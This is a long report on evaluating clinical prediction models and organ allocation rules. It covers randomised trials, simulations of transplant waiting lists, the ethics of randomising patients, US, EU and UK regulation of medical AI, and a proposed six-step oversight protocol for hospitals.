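Most of these women gained little or nothing from chemotherapy, but younger women did benefit. In RxPONDER, women who had not reached menopause did clearly worse without it. TAILORx found no difference overall, but *Clinical Utility of Multigene Profiling Assays in Early-Stage Invasive Breast Cancer* reports that chemotherapy reduced distant recurrences by 6.5 percentage points over nine years among women aged 50 or under with scores of 21 to 25. MINDACT also showed a gap of about five points after eight years in women aged 50 or under.

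Chemotherapy may help these women partly by shutting down their ovaries, which lowers the hormones that feed the tumour. If so, drugs that suppress the ovaries might work as well. Either way, only the randomised comparison showed that a single cut-off for all ages would have denied some younger women a useful treatment.

*Metabolomic analysis of serum may refine 21-gene expression assay risk recurrence stratification* criticises the score cut-offs used in the TAILORx trial. The randomised group included 2,373 women with scores below 18, which doctors already considered low. These women made up about a third of the group and probably had little to gain from chemotherapy, so including them brought the average benefit closer to zero. Women with scores of 26 to 30 all received chemotherapy, so the trial could not show whether some of them could have avoided it.

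TAILORx also doesn't prove that the score identifies who benefits from chemotherapy, because the result would have been the same if chemotherapy didn't help women at any score. The evidence that women with high scores do benefit comes from reanalyses of an older trial.

OPTIMA compared the two strategies as a whole. SurvivorNet reported that 91.5% of the standard group and 90.4% of the test-directed group were alive without invasive breast cancer after five years. The researchers had agreed with patients and doctors to accept a loss of up to 3 percentage points. But people with high scores got chemotherapy in both groups, so nearly all of any loss would fall on the 68% with low scores, and a 3-point loss overall would mean a loss of about 4.4 points for them. The observed difference of 1.2 points is well below that.

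When people don't follow their assigned treatment, the two groups look more alike, which is a particular problem in a trial meant to show that one option is no worse. The ASCO Post therefore also gives results for people who did follow it. Among those with low scores, 97.0% of the chemotherapy group and 96.0% of the other group were alive without distant recurrence. The trial can't rule out a small benefit from chemotherapy. It also doesn't show whether chemotherapy helps premenopausal women under 40, because it excluded them (CancerNetwork, 2026).

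### Withholding stronger antibiotics

Doctors often give hospital patients broad antibiotics in case the infection resists ordinary ones. The INSPIRE trials tested a prompt that appeared when a doctor ordered one for a patient whose estimated risk of a resistant infection was below 10% (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Extended-Spectrum Antibiotic Prescription Reduced With Help of Stewardship Prompt*). The prompt showed this estimate and recommended a standard antibiotic. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (2025) randomised 92 hospitals, and a companion trial tested the prompt for skin infections.

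In the skin trial, doctors who received the prompt used extended-spectrum antibiotics on 28% fewer days, according to ContagionLive. CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections* reports that in both trials, patients whose doctors received the prompt stayed in hospital no longer than other patients and moved to intensive care about as often. They benefited mainly from less exposure to drugs they probably didn't need. The prompt appeared when doctors were choosing an antibiotic and named a specific alternative, which may be why so many followed it.

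### An accurate score that changed almost nothing

A Dutch trial shows that a good AUC can matter little. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), researchers randomised 1,303 emergency patients to care with or without RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score that predicts death within 31 days from age, sex and blood tests. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for doctors' own impressions.

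Doctors saw the score after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan. They changed the plan for one of 644 patients. Forty-five patients died in each group, and admissions and length of stay were similar. The score surprised the doctors in about half of cases, but they evidently saw no reason to act on it. A doctor can't tell from a high risk of death within a month which treatment would lower that risk. The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect on deaths.

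*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviewed 54 randomised trials of medical AI. Ten of the 14 trials of prediction or decision support had results in a positive direction. In the other four, the output often came as alerts that interrupted doctors and needed a response, and doctors ignored many of them.

### Trials in which fewer patients died

CONCERN is a model that detects when nurses are worried about a patient. Nurses who notice a subtle change check the patient more often and write more notes, and the model turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon for the whole team. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units to show or hide the icon. The final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

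The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. Patients died in 0.55% of stays with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, as NEJM Journal Watch summarises. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely with the icon. This is consistent with staff noticing deterioration sooner and acting on it, although the trial doesn't show which of their actions prevented deaths.

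Rossetti and colleagues counted only deaths that came before any other serious event, so they left out patients who moved to intensive care and died there. The icon led to more transfers to intensive care, which could explain some of the drop in counted deaths but not all of it. At the usual-care rate, the icon group would have had about 314 counted deaths, 133 more than the 181 it had, but it had only about 58 more transfers than expected.

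A bigger worry is that the researchers excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the outcomes occurred. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, this exclusion would have removed more dying patients from the icon group. A count of all deaths in each group, including those of the excluded patients, would be more convincing.

Other trials make it plausible that acting on predictions can save lives. In one, doctors received alerts when an AI reading of a patient's electrocardiogram indicated a high risk of death. The 90-day death rate fell from 4.3% to 3.6%. The drop occurred mainly among patients with high-risk readings, who also received more intensive care.

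Like the pneumonia research of the 1990s, the COACH trial in Canada examined which patients can safely go home. According to HCPLive, it randomised the order in which ten hospitals began using a risk score for people who arrived with acute heart failure. Doctors could send low-risk patients home early, with prompt follow-up at a clinic, and admit those at high risk. The share of patients who died or were admitted for cardiovascular causes within 30 days fell from 14.5% to 12.1%. The trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the clinic, and sending the same patients home without follow-up might have been dangerous.

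### An alert that may have caused deaths

The clearest warning of harm comes from a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The alerts detected injuries that had already begun rather than predicting them. Among 6,030 randomised hospital patients, 21.3% of those with an alert and 20.9% of those without one got worse, needed dialysis or died within two weeks.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the other patients. Doctors who received alerts changed some of their treatment, but these changes did not appear to explain the higher death rate. Only 765 patients were at those hospitals, and a difference in one subgroup can arise by chance. But the researchers had planned to look at each hospital separately, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Checking only whether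 the alerts correctly identified kidney injury would not have revealed the difference in deaths.

### Ranking patients for an ambulance

The trial most similar to organ allocation was about dispatching ambulances. In two Swedish regions, dispatchers often have several patients waiting and only one free ambulance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a model that marked the patient at highest risk. Each time a dispatcher had to choose, a computer randomly showed or hid the mark. The trial included only calls that nurses had judged to be lower priority.

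The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS score, based on vital signs measured later. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 cases with the model and 62.5% of 585 cases without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Changing only the random seed used to fill in missing data could make the result lose statistical significance.

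Dispatchers followed the model in 80.9% of cases. If they had always followed it, they would have been correct 72.2% of the time. This implies that when they overrode it, the model's choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. Spangler and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and dispatchers may have had good reasons to override the model that vital signs don't reflect. But the result is evidence against assuming that human overrides improve a ranking.

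The researchers suspect that some dispatchers also tried to get around the random assignment by repeating requests in the hope of seeing a prediction. More cases ended up in the model group than chance would usually produce, and many of the excluded cases had started in the group without the model.

The trial showed better ranking but didn't test whether this improved patients' recovery. A liver allocation trial would have to test more than ranking, because the sickest patient isn't always the one a transplant helps most.

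### Why transplant services rarely randomise

Transplant services have almost never tested an allocation rule in a randomised trial. One reason is that patients on the same list compete for the same organs. Suppose a trial ranks half the patients by a new rule and half by the old one. Maria, ranked by the new rule, moves ahead of Noah, ranked by the old one, so she gets a liver and he dies. If the old rule had ranked them both, Noah would have lived and Maria would have died. The trial would record a survivor in the new group and a death in the old one, although the new rule did not change the number of deaths.

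Randomising whole regions avoids this if each region keeps its own organs, but most modern schemes share organs widely, and there are few regions to compare. A trial would also need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in waiting-list deaths from 10% to 8%, and more if it randomised regions. The whole UK liver list had only 781 people in 2024/25.

It would be easier to randomise the rule for each organ. Suppose an urgency rule would offer a liver to Olga and a benefit rule would offer it to Peter. The computer picks one of the rules at random, and researchers follow both patients and add up their years of life. Over many livers, they could see which rule's choices led to more years. The UK computer already picks between two lists at random, so the mechanism exists. But this design measures the effect of one decision at a time. If a rule leaves sicker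 people on the list month after month, both groups in the trial will come from that same list, so comparing them would miss this effect.

### What a simulation of the waiting list can show

Transplant services usually rely on simulation instead. A typical program works as follows.

1. It takes records of real patients and donated organs, in the order in which they arrived.
2. For each organ, it ranks the waiting patients by the rule under test.
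3. It uses past decisions to estimate the chance that each surgeon accepts the offer, and draws the answer at random.
4. It removes the recipient from the list and uses a survival model to estimate how long that person lives.
5. It lets the other patients' health change as their records show. If a patient really received a transplant but doesn't in the simulation, the program must borrow or predict the rest of that patient's history without one.

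Researchers run the program many times under each rule. This lets them compare rules on the same patients and organs, which no real trial can do, without harming anyone if a rule turns out badly. They can also see which patients do worse under each rule. The US lung committee used this kind of modelling to set its 15% limit on ease of delivery.

A simulation has to predict what would have happened to patients, and if it uses the same survival model as the rule, it can repeat the rule's errors. The UK model wrongly predicted that cancer would lengthen a patient's life without a transplant. A simulation that used this model to determine when patients die would underestimate how many cancer patients die without a transplant, so the ranking would look better than it was.

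People also change their behaviour when allocation rules change. A simulation that kept adding patients to the US lung waiting list at the old rate would not have predicted the drop in the list after 2005. Surgeons may become more or less willing to accept an organ. Simulations are therefore more reliable for comparing similar rules than for predicting how many lives a very different rule will save.

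### Whether it would be ethical to test a rule on part of the list

Patients who need a liver can't realistically refuse to take part in a trial of the only waiting list. A patient who dies after being randomly placed behind someone else might reasonably have objected to the random choice. The Swedish ambulance researchers got permission to include patients without asking them first and told them afterwards, but those patients had lower-priority conditions and usually risked only a longer wait.

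On the other hand, introducing an untested rule for everyone is also an experiment, and it is harder to learn from. If experts honestly disagree about which rule is better, nobody in a fair trial is knowingly given the worse one. Introducing the UK score gradually would also have exposed fewer people to its error about cancer. US regulations already let the transplant network test experimental allocation policies if it has a research design and a plan for analysing the data.

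Randomisation is much harder to defend when a new rule corrects a known injustice. Once researchers knew that creatinine gave women too few points, keeping half of them on the old score for a trial would have been wrong. The case for a trial is strongest when two rules rank patients differently and the evidence doesn't clearly favour either, as with the UK's choice between ranking patients by benefit and by need. If a service can't introduce a change everywhere at once, choosing the order at random takes little extra effort and is fairer than letting the best-organised hospitals go first.

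### Models that change faster than trials

The Swedish trial ran for almost four years, and Spangler and colleagues retrained their model twice during it, keeping the same method and adding newer data. They were testing a way of building and using a model, so the result applies to that process more than to any one version. This approach addresses some developers' objection that a trial may take years, by which time they will have replaced the model.

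After a larger change to a model, an old trial may no longer apply. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how to put limits on the effect of a new model using data from an earlier trial. Suppose 10% of patients in the trial died with no model and 8% died with the old one. Suppose also that the new model gives the same output as the old one for 98% of patients, and that 8% of those patients died with the old model. The death rate with the new model would then be between 7.8%, if none of the other 2% died, and 9.8%, if all of them did, which is still below 10%. But if the models agree on only 90% of patients, the same calculation gives a range of 7.2% to 17.2%, so the new model could be much worse than none. These figures ignore chance variation in the trial data, which would widen both ranges.

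*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing results from an earlier trial for patients on whom the old and new models agree, so that a new trial can concentrate on the rest. This requires similar patients in both trials, the same treatment after an alert, and doctors who follow the advice about as often as before. The last condition can easily fail, because doctors who distrust the old model may ignore a correct alert from the new one, or doctors may trust the new one too readily because it is said to be better. Chen and Oberst allow for these changes in trust and recommend designing the first trial with later versions of the model in mind.

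The objection that randomised trials take too long is strongest when the outcome takes years to appear, as with breast cancer or survival after a transplant. It is weak for hospital alerts, because most outcomes occur within weeks and the computer can randomise at almost no cost. The CONCERN trial ran for one year at each of two health systems and covered more than 60,000 hospital stays in total.

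## What regulators, standards and transplant authorities require

A developer can usually bring a prediction model into hospitals without a trial like CONCERN or TAILORx. The rules that apply mostly cover the model's accuracy, though a few cover what doctors do with the predictions or what happens to patients. Transplant authorities govern organ allocation formulas under separate rules, which focus more on deaths and survival.

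### Which software the FDA reviews

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets that exemption. Software must meet four conditions to qualify:

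- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

A calculator that applies the PREVENT equations to a patient's cholesterol and blood pressure, and shows the doctor how it reached the answer, could meet all four criteria. The AI that read electrocardiograms in the earlier trial would fail the first.

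The FDA issued its current guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. It replaced a 2022 version that critics thought imposed conditions Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

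The fourth condition is about whether a doctor can follow the software's reasoning. That would help with an error like the one in the pneumonia study, where anyone reading the logistic regression could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk. It would not have helped at the cancer centre that rationed radiotherapy, where the model's only input was tumour growth rate and it correctly linked fast growth to shorter survival. Doctors could have understood that model completely without knowing how radiotherapy affected those patients. The FDA also does not check the accuracy of exempt software.

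When software does count as a device, the manufacturer usually has to show only that it is about as safe and effective as a device already on the market. For a prediction model, accuracy on collected data can be enough. This helps explain why researchers had measured outcomes such as death for so few of the AI devices that Shroff counted.

On 7 January 2026 the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The guidance covered whether the software's output is linked to the disease, whether the software calculates correctly, and whether the output serves its purpose in the intended patients. Developers could often satisfy even the last part with accuracy figures, so the withdrawal removed no general requirement to show that patients do better.

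Manufacturers must also tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused. This reporting works poorly for self-fulfilling predictions, because when a patient dies as the model predicted, nobody has an obvious reason to suspect the model.

### Updates agreed in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes to a device. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, describes three parts: the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will make and test them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. Having a plan is optional, but a manufacturer that keeps to an approved one can update its model without a new application.

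These plans spare manufacturers repeated reviews and let patients benefit sooner from a better model. But a plan that tests only accuracy could make a harmful model harder to detect. If the cancer centre's model were a regulated device, such a plan might let the manufacturer refit it whenever predicted survival no longer matched observed survival, which would hide the extra deaths, as the earlier example showed.

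A safer plan would require the manufacturer to find out whether treatment had changed before refitting the model. If treatment had changed, the manufacturer would need to estimate survival with and without treatment separately, instead of fitting the model to the latest outcomes. A manufacturer could propose such a condition under current law.

### The American model card and its removal

Many American doctors see predictions inside their electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for this software. Its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) cites 2021 survey data in which 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had a certified system.

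Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, in a list often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives some of them: who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. In a letter opposing the model card's removal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label.

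One item on the card covers evidence that using the tool improves outcomes, such as deaths or length of stay. The rule, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), lets developers mark this item as not available, along with the items for tests on outside data and on the hospital's own patients. A card can therefore comply with the rule without any evidence that the tool improves outcomes.

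ONC is removing the model card requirement. The final rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, and the requirement stays in the regulations until then. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that HTI-5 also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools and keep the information up to date. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final version removes 14 and revises seven, but it keeps the proposed cuts to the rules on predictive tools.

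ONC's reasons were that doctors rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. The first reason is a fair criticism of the cards as a bedside tool. But most public comments opposed removing the cards, and some pointed out that their main readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. Those teams can use a long list of facts that a doctor has no time to read.

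Relying on the FDA for safety is also inadequate for tools it doesn't review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that for many of these tools, only the nondiscrimination rule applies. That rule requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It is well suited to problems like the race term in the kidney equations, but it could miss a model trained on data from unequal care that uses none of these inputs.

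Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that if doctors have treated a group of patients poorly, an accurate model will predict that the group does badly, and a hospital may then withhold treatment because of the prediction. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 30% to 60% in two districts. Doctors have treated 90% of patients in the first district and 40% in the second, so survival has been 57% and 42%. A model that includes the district will predict those figures and be perfectly calibrated in both places. If the hospital reserves treatment for patients with at least a 50% predicted chance of survival, no one in the second district will receive it, even though it would help them as much as it helps patients in the first.

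After 28 December, a hospital can still use the purchase contract to demand the information on a model card, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Large hospital groups may be able to insist on this, but small hospitals will probably find it harder, and they are less likely to have statisticians who can check a tool.

### European device and AI law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, defines medical devices to include software intended for the "prediction" or "prognosis" of disease. Software that informs treatment decisions goes into a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and into the highest if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must check the manufacturer's evidence before the software goes on sale.

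The manufacturer must show a clinical benefit, which can be better patient outcomes but can also be better diagnosis or management of care. After the software is on the market, the manufacturer must keep collecting evidence and report serious incidents. These requirements let the authorities ask more about outcomes than they could if they checked only accuracy, but they do not generally require a trial in which some doctors work without the model.

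A hospital that builds its own model can skip the notified body's review if it uses the model only in-house and no suitable product is on the market. It must still document the model, review experience from using it and correct any problems. The cancer centre built its model from its own records, so in Europe it might well qualify for this exemption. Detecting the extra deaths would then depend largely on the centre's own review.

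The EU's AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems, but none of these apply yet. They were due to start for standalone systems on 2 August 2026, until an amending regulation postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says it came into force on 27 July. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Standalone systems include software that sets priorities for ambulances, so the duties would apply to a model like the one in the Swedish trial from the earlier date.

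Once the duties apply, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore its output and stop it. They must also be made aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Hospitals will have to monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. These duties may achieve little if staff rarely disagree with the software or cannot tell when it is wrong.

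A system's automatic logs also have to be kept for only six months, unless another law requires longer. That is long enough to study a sepsis alert, but if a model affects survival over five years, a hospital could delete the record of what doctors saw long before anyone knew how the patients had done.

The Act addresses part of the problem with retraining by requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Liley and colleagues analysed this danger. The requirement may not cover a model that the manufacturer refits once a year, since such a model does not learn continuously, although the same errors can build up.

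The European Medicines Agency published a reflection paper on AI in September 2024. The paper covers the use of AI in medicines from laboratory research to monitoring after approval, and classifies using AI to choose a drug's patients or doses as high-risk. It is advice to drug companies and isn't legally binding. It would be relevant if a company sought approval for a drug to be given only to patients a model selects, but it doesn't govern a hospital's decision about who gets an existing treatment.

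### The British regulator's programme

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. The main regulations date from 2002 and follow an older European law, whose definition of a device did not mention prediction or prognosis. Software that helps doctors choose a treatment can still qualify as a device, but whether a model that only forecasts survival qualifies is less clear than in the EU.

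Stronger rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. Manufacturers must collect information on how their devices perform in use and look for trends in incidents. As in the American and European systems, a bad outcome counts as an incident only if someone connects it with the software.

The MHRA has also been working out which rules should apply to AI. Since 2024 its AI Airlock has let developers test products under supervision, partly to find out where existing rules don't fit AI. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. Neither creates legal duties, so a British hospital choosing a model can't treat them as evidence that anyone has checked it.

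### Why allocation formulas take a different route

Whether a formula counts as a medical device depends mainly on its purpose. A company that sold a calculator for predicting survival with liver disease might need to follow device law. When a transplant service uses the same formula to rank a waiting list, it becomes part of a public rule about who is offered an organ. In the United States, MELD 3.0 and the lung score took effect as transplant policy without going through FDA device clearance.

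The position in Europe is less certain. The words "prediction" and "prognosis" are broad enough to cover a survival model, and the AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. But ranking patients who are already eligible may not count as deciding eligibility, and a short published formula may not count as AI. Regulators would do well to settle these questions before December 2027, particularly if transplant services start replacing their formulas with machine learning.

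American organ allocation is still regulated, even though it falls outside device law. A committee of OPTN, the US transplant network, drafts a policy change, asks for public comment, revises the draft and sends it to the board for a vote. The federal health secretary oversees the network and can review its policies. Federal regulations require these policies to make the best use of donated organs and to avoid wasting them or using them in futile transplants.

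Each allocation policy must also have performance indicators. For a proposed change, the network must give baseline figures and the amount of improvement it expects. It then tracks results such as deaths on the waiting list, transplant rates and survival after transplant. Monitoring of this kind made it possible to see how women fared after the switch to MELD 3.0. No rule described so far requires a hospital to do the same for a risk model.

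The American process has two weaknesses. It relies on before-and-after comparisons, and the board can cut it short, as it did with the emergency lung weights.

In the UK, the Liver Advisory Group writes the liver transplant policy for NHS Blood and Transplant. A smaller core group reviews the rules and reports to the advisory group, and annual meetings with patient groups cover the principles. A separate committee approved transplant policies until it was disbanded in 2020. NHS Blood and Transplant's Clinical Audit, Risk and Effectiveness Group now approves them and must review the guidance every year. It approved the present version in August 2025.

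That version made two changes that did not involve the survival models. It raised the number of livers an adult transplant programme may have accepted at one time from three to four, and it dropped time in intensive care from the criteria for deciding whether a donor's liver is suitable for splitting between two patients. The first change could let a busy centre accept a liver it would otherwise have had to refuse, and the second affects how many livers can help both a child and an adult. A review of only the models' accuracy would miss both changes, as it would have missed the 2019 software error.

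NHS Blood and Transplant writes the policy, runs the computer that applies it and handles cases in which a centre breaks the rules. The people who know the scheme best can therefore correct it quickly, but they are also largely checking their own work. The liver score's mistake about cancer lasted for more than four years before the first refit, though an outside statistician with access to the formula might have found it quickly.

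### Checklists for researchers

Researchers have written their own standards for prediction models. These are voluntary unless a journal or another organisation insists on them.

| Standard | Purpose | What it covers about treatment | What it covers about patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting how researchers built and tested a model | Treatments patients received, and how the analysis handled them | How well the model predicts them |
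| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging the quality and risk of bias of such studies | Mainly indirect, through the choice of patients and analysis | How well the study measured them |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting early studies of AI in live care | How doctors used the advice and when they departed from it | Errors and harms, usually in small numbers |
| American Joint Committee on Cancer checklist (2016) | Deciding which cancer survival models to endorse | Which initial treatments patients received, and how often | How well the model predicts survival |

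The cancer committee's checklist has 16 criteria. A model must predict survival from facts known at a clearly defined starting point, and researchers must have tested it on patients outside the group used to build it and reported its discrimination and calibration. The committee rejects models whose test data included too few deaths or patients with almost no follow-up. Many published models would fail these sensible requirements.

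The cancer centre's model could meet every one of these requirements. It predicts six-month survival from a measurement taken before treatment, and it would be well calibrated at any similar hospital that treats everyone. The researchers could report that all the patients had radiotherapy. They would then have disclosed the most important fact about the model, but the checklist would not have required anyone to ask what would happen if doctors used the model to withhold radiotherapy.

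Van Amsterdam and colleagues complain that treatment protocols usually adopt models because they were accurate in validation studies, and that several guidelines and reviews reflect this habit. Defenders of the checklists can fairly reply that they were written to improve the reporting and testing of predictions, which was badly needed, with no promise that an accurate model would improve care. But this does not justify a hospital in treating a completed checklist as permission to change treatment.

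DECIDE-AI comes closest to covering how predictions affect patients, because researchers who follow it report whether doctors changed their decisions. If a study showed doctors withdrawing treatment from one group of patients, a hospital would at least know where to look for harm. Most such studies are too small to measure an effect on deaths.

### An oversight protocol

A hospital or transplant service could fill most of these gaps in six steps. It would complete the first three, and set the stopping rule in step 6, before it starts using a model. The table separates what current rules require from what researchers propose.

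| Step | Required in December 2026 | Only proposed by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision the model will guide | Device manufacturers must state an intended use; so must suppliers of predictive tools in certified US record software, until 28 December | Naming the threshold and the exact treatment options |
| 2. Describe who was treated before | No specific duty in device or AI law; the TRIPOD+AI and cancer checklists cover it voluntarily | Giving treatment rates for each group the model separates |
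| 3. Estimate the outcome under each option | US allocation proposals must project their improvement; no equivalent duty for hospital models | Separate predictions with and without the treatment |
| 4. Track treatment rates and overrides | No specific duty; the AI Act's logging duties start in 2027 or 2028 | Comparing actual treatment with the old policy, group by group |
| 5. Track outcomes by subgroup | US allocation policies need performance indicators; device manufacturers must report serious incidents | Comparing patients with a random group treated without the model |
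| 6. Set a rule for stopping | Manufacturers must correct unsafe devices; emergency US allocation policies expire | A numerical limit, fixed before the model comes into use |

At the cancer centre, the first three steps of the protocol would have been enough to show that the model should not be used yet. The decision is to withhold radiotherapy from patients whose predicted six-month survival is below 60%. Under the past policy, every patient received radiotherapy, and survival was 70% for slow-growing tumours and 50% for fast-growing ones. The centre cannot estimate survival without radiotherapy from its records, because they contain no untreated patients. Under the protocol, it would have to find or run a trial that measures this before using the model.

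Suppose instead that the centre wrongly concludes from an unreliable study that patients with fast-growing tumours survive just as well without radiotherapy. It stops giving them radiotherapy, and their survival falls to 30%. In the fourth step, the centre confirms that the share of these patients receiving radiotherapy has dropped from 100% to zero, so it knows whose outcomes to watch.

The centre's stopping rule could be to pause if no more than 5 of the first 20 untreated patients, or no more than 14 of the first 40, are alive after six months. If survival were still 50%, the check at 20 patients would cause a false alarm about 2% of the time and the check at 40 about 4%. If survival were 30%, the first check would detect the lower survival about 42% of the time and the second about 81%. More frequent checks would detect harm sooner but cause more false alarms.

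Delay is a bigger problem than false alarms. If ten such patients arrive each month, the fortieth arrives at the end of the fourth month, and that patient's six-month outcome is known at the end of the tenth. By then, 100 patients will have gone without radiotherapy, leading to about 20 extra deaths within six months of diagnosis, some of them still to come. Counting deaths as they happen would give an earlier warning. The centre could also withhold treatment from only the first 40 patients and wait for their results, which would limit the expected harm to about eight extra deaths. A randomised comparison would be better still.

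Overrides should be recorded separately, because a hospital that records only final decisions can't learn how often its staff and software disagree. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide in advance whether it will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that approvals rose to 84% after human review, according to records released after a lawsuit. Reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved. The figures don't show who was right, but authorities can use them to decide which cases to investigate.

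A transplant service needs the same steps, but should pay more attention to which patients a change harms. Suppose a new score is introduced for a waiting list of 600 older and 150 younger adults. Deaths fall from 12% to 9% among the older patients and rise from 6% to 10% among the younger ones. The score looks successful because total deaths fall from 81 to 69, but six more younger patients die. The service might decide that this is acceptable, but it should have to say so publicly, and it should announce before the change how large a rise in deaths it would tolerate in any group.

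A transplant service can't stop ranking patients while it investigates, so its stopping rule has to specify how to rank them instead. The service therefore has to keep the previous formula ready to run, with up-to-date test results for everyone on the list. An expiry date, like the one on the emergency lung policy, is also useful because anyone who wants to keep the new rule must then present evidence that it worked.
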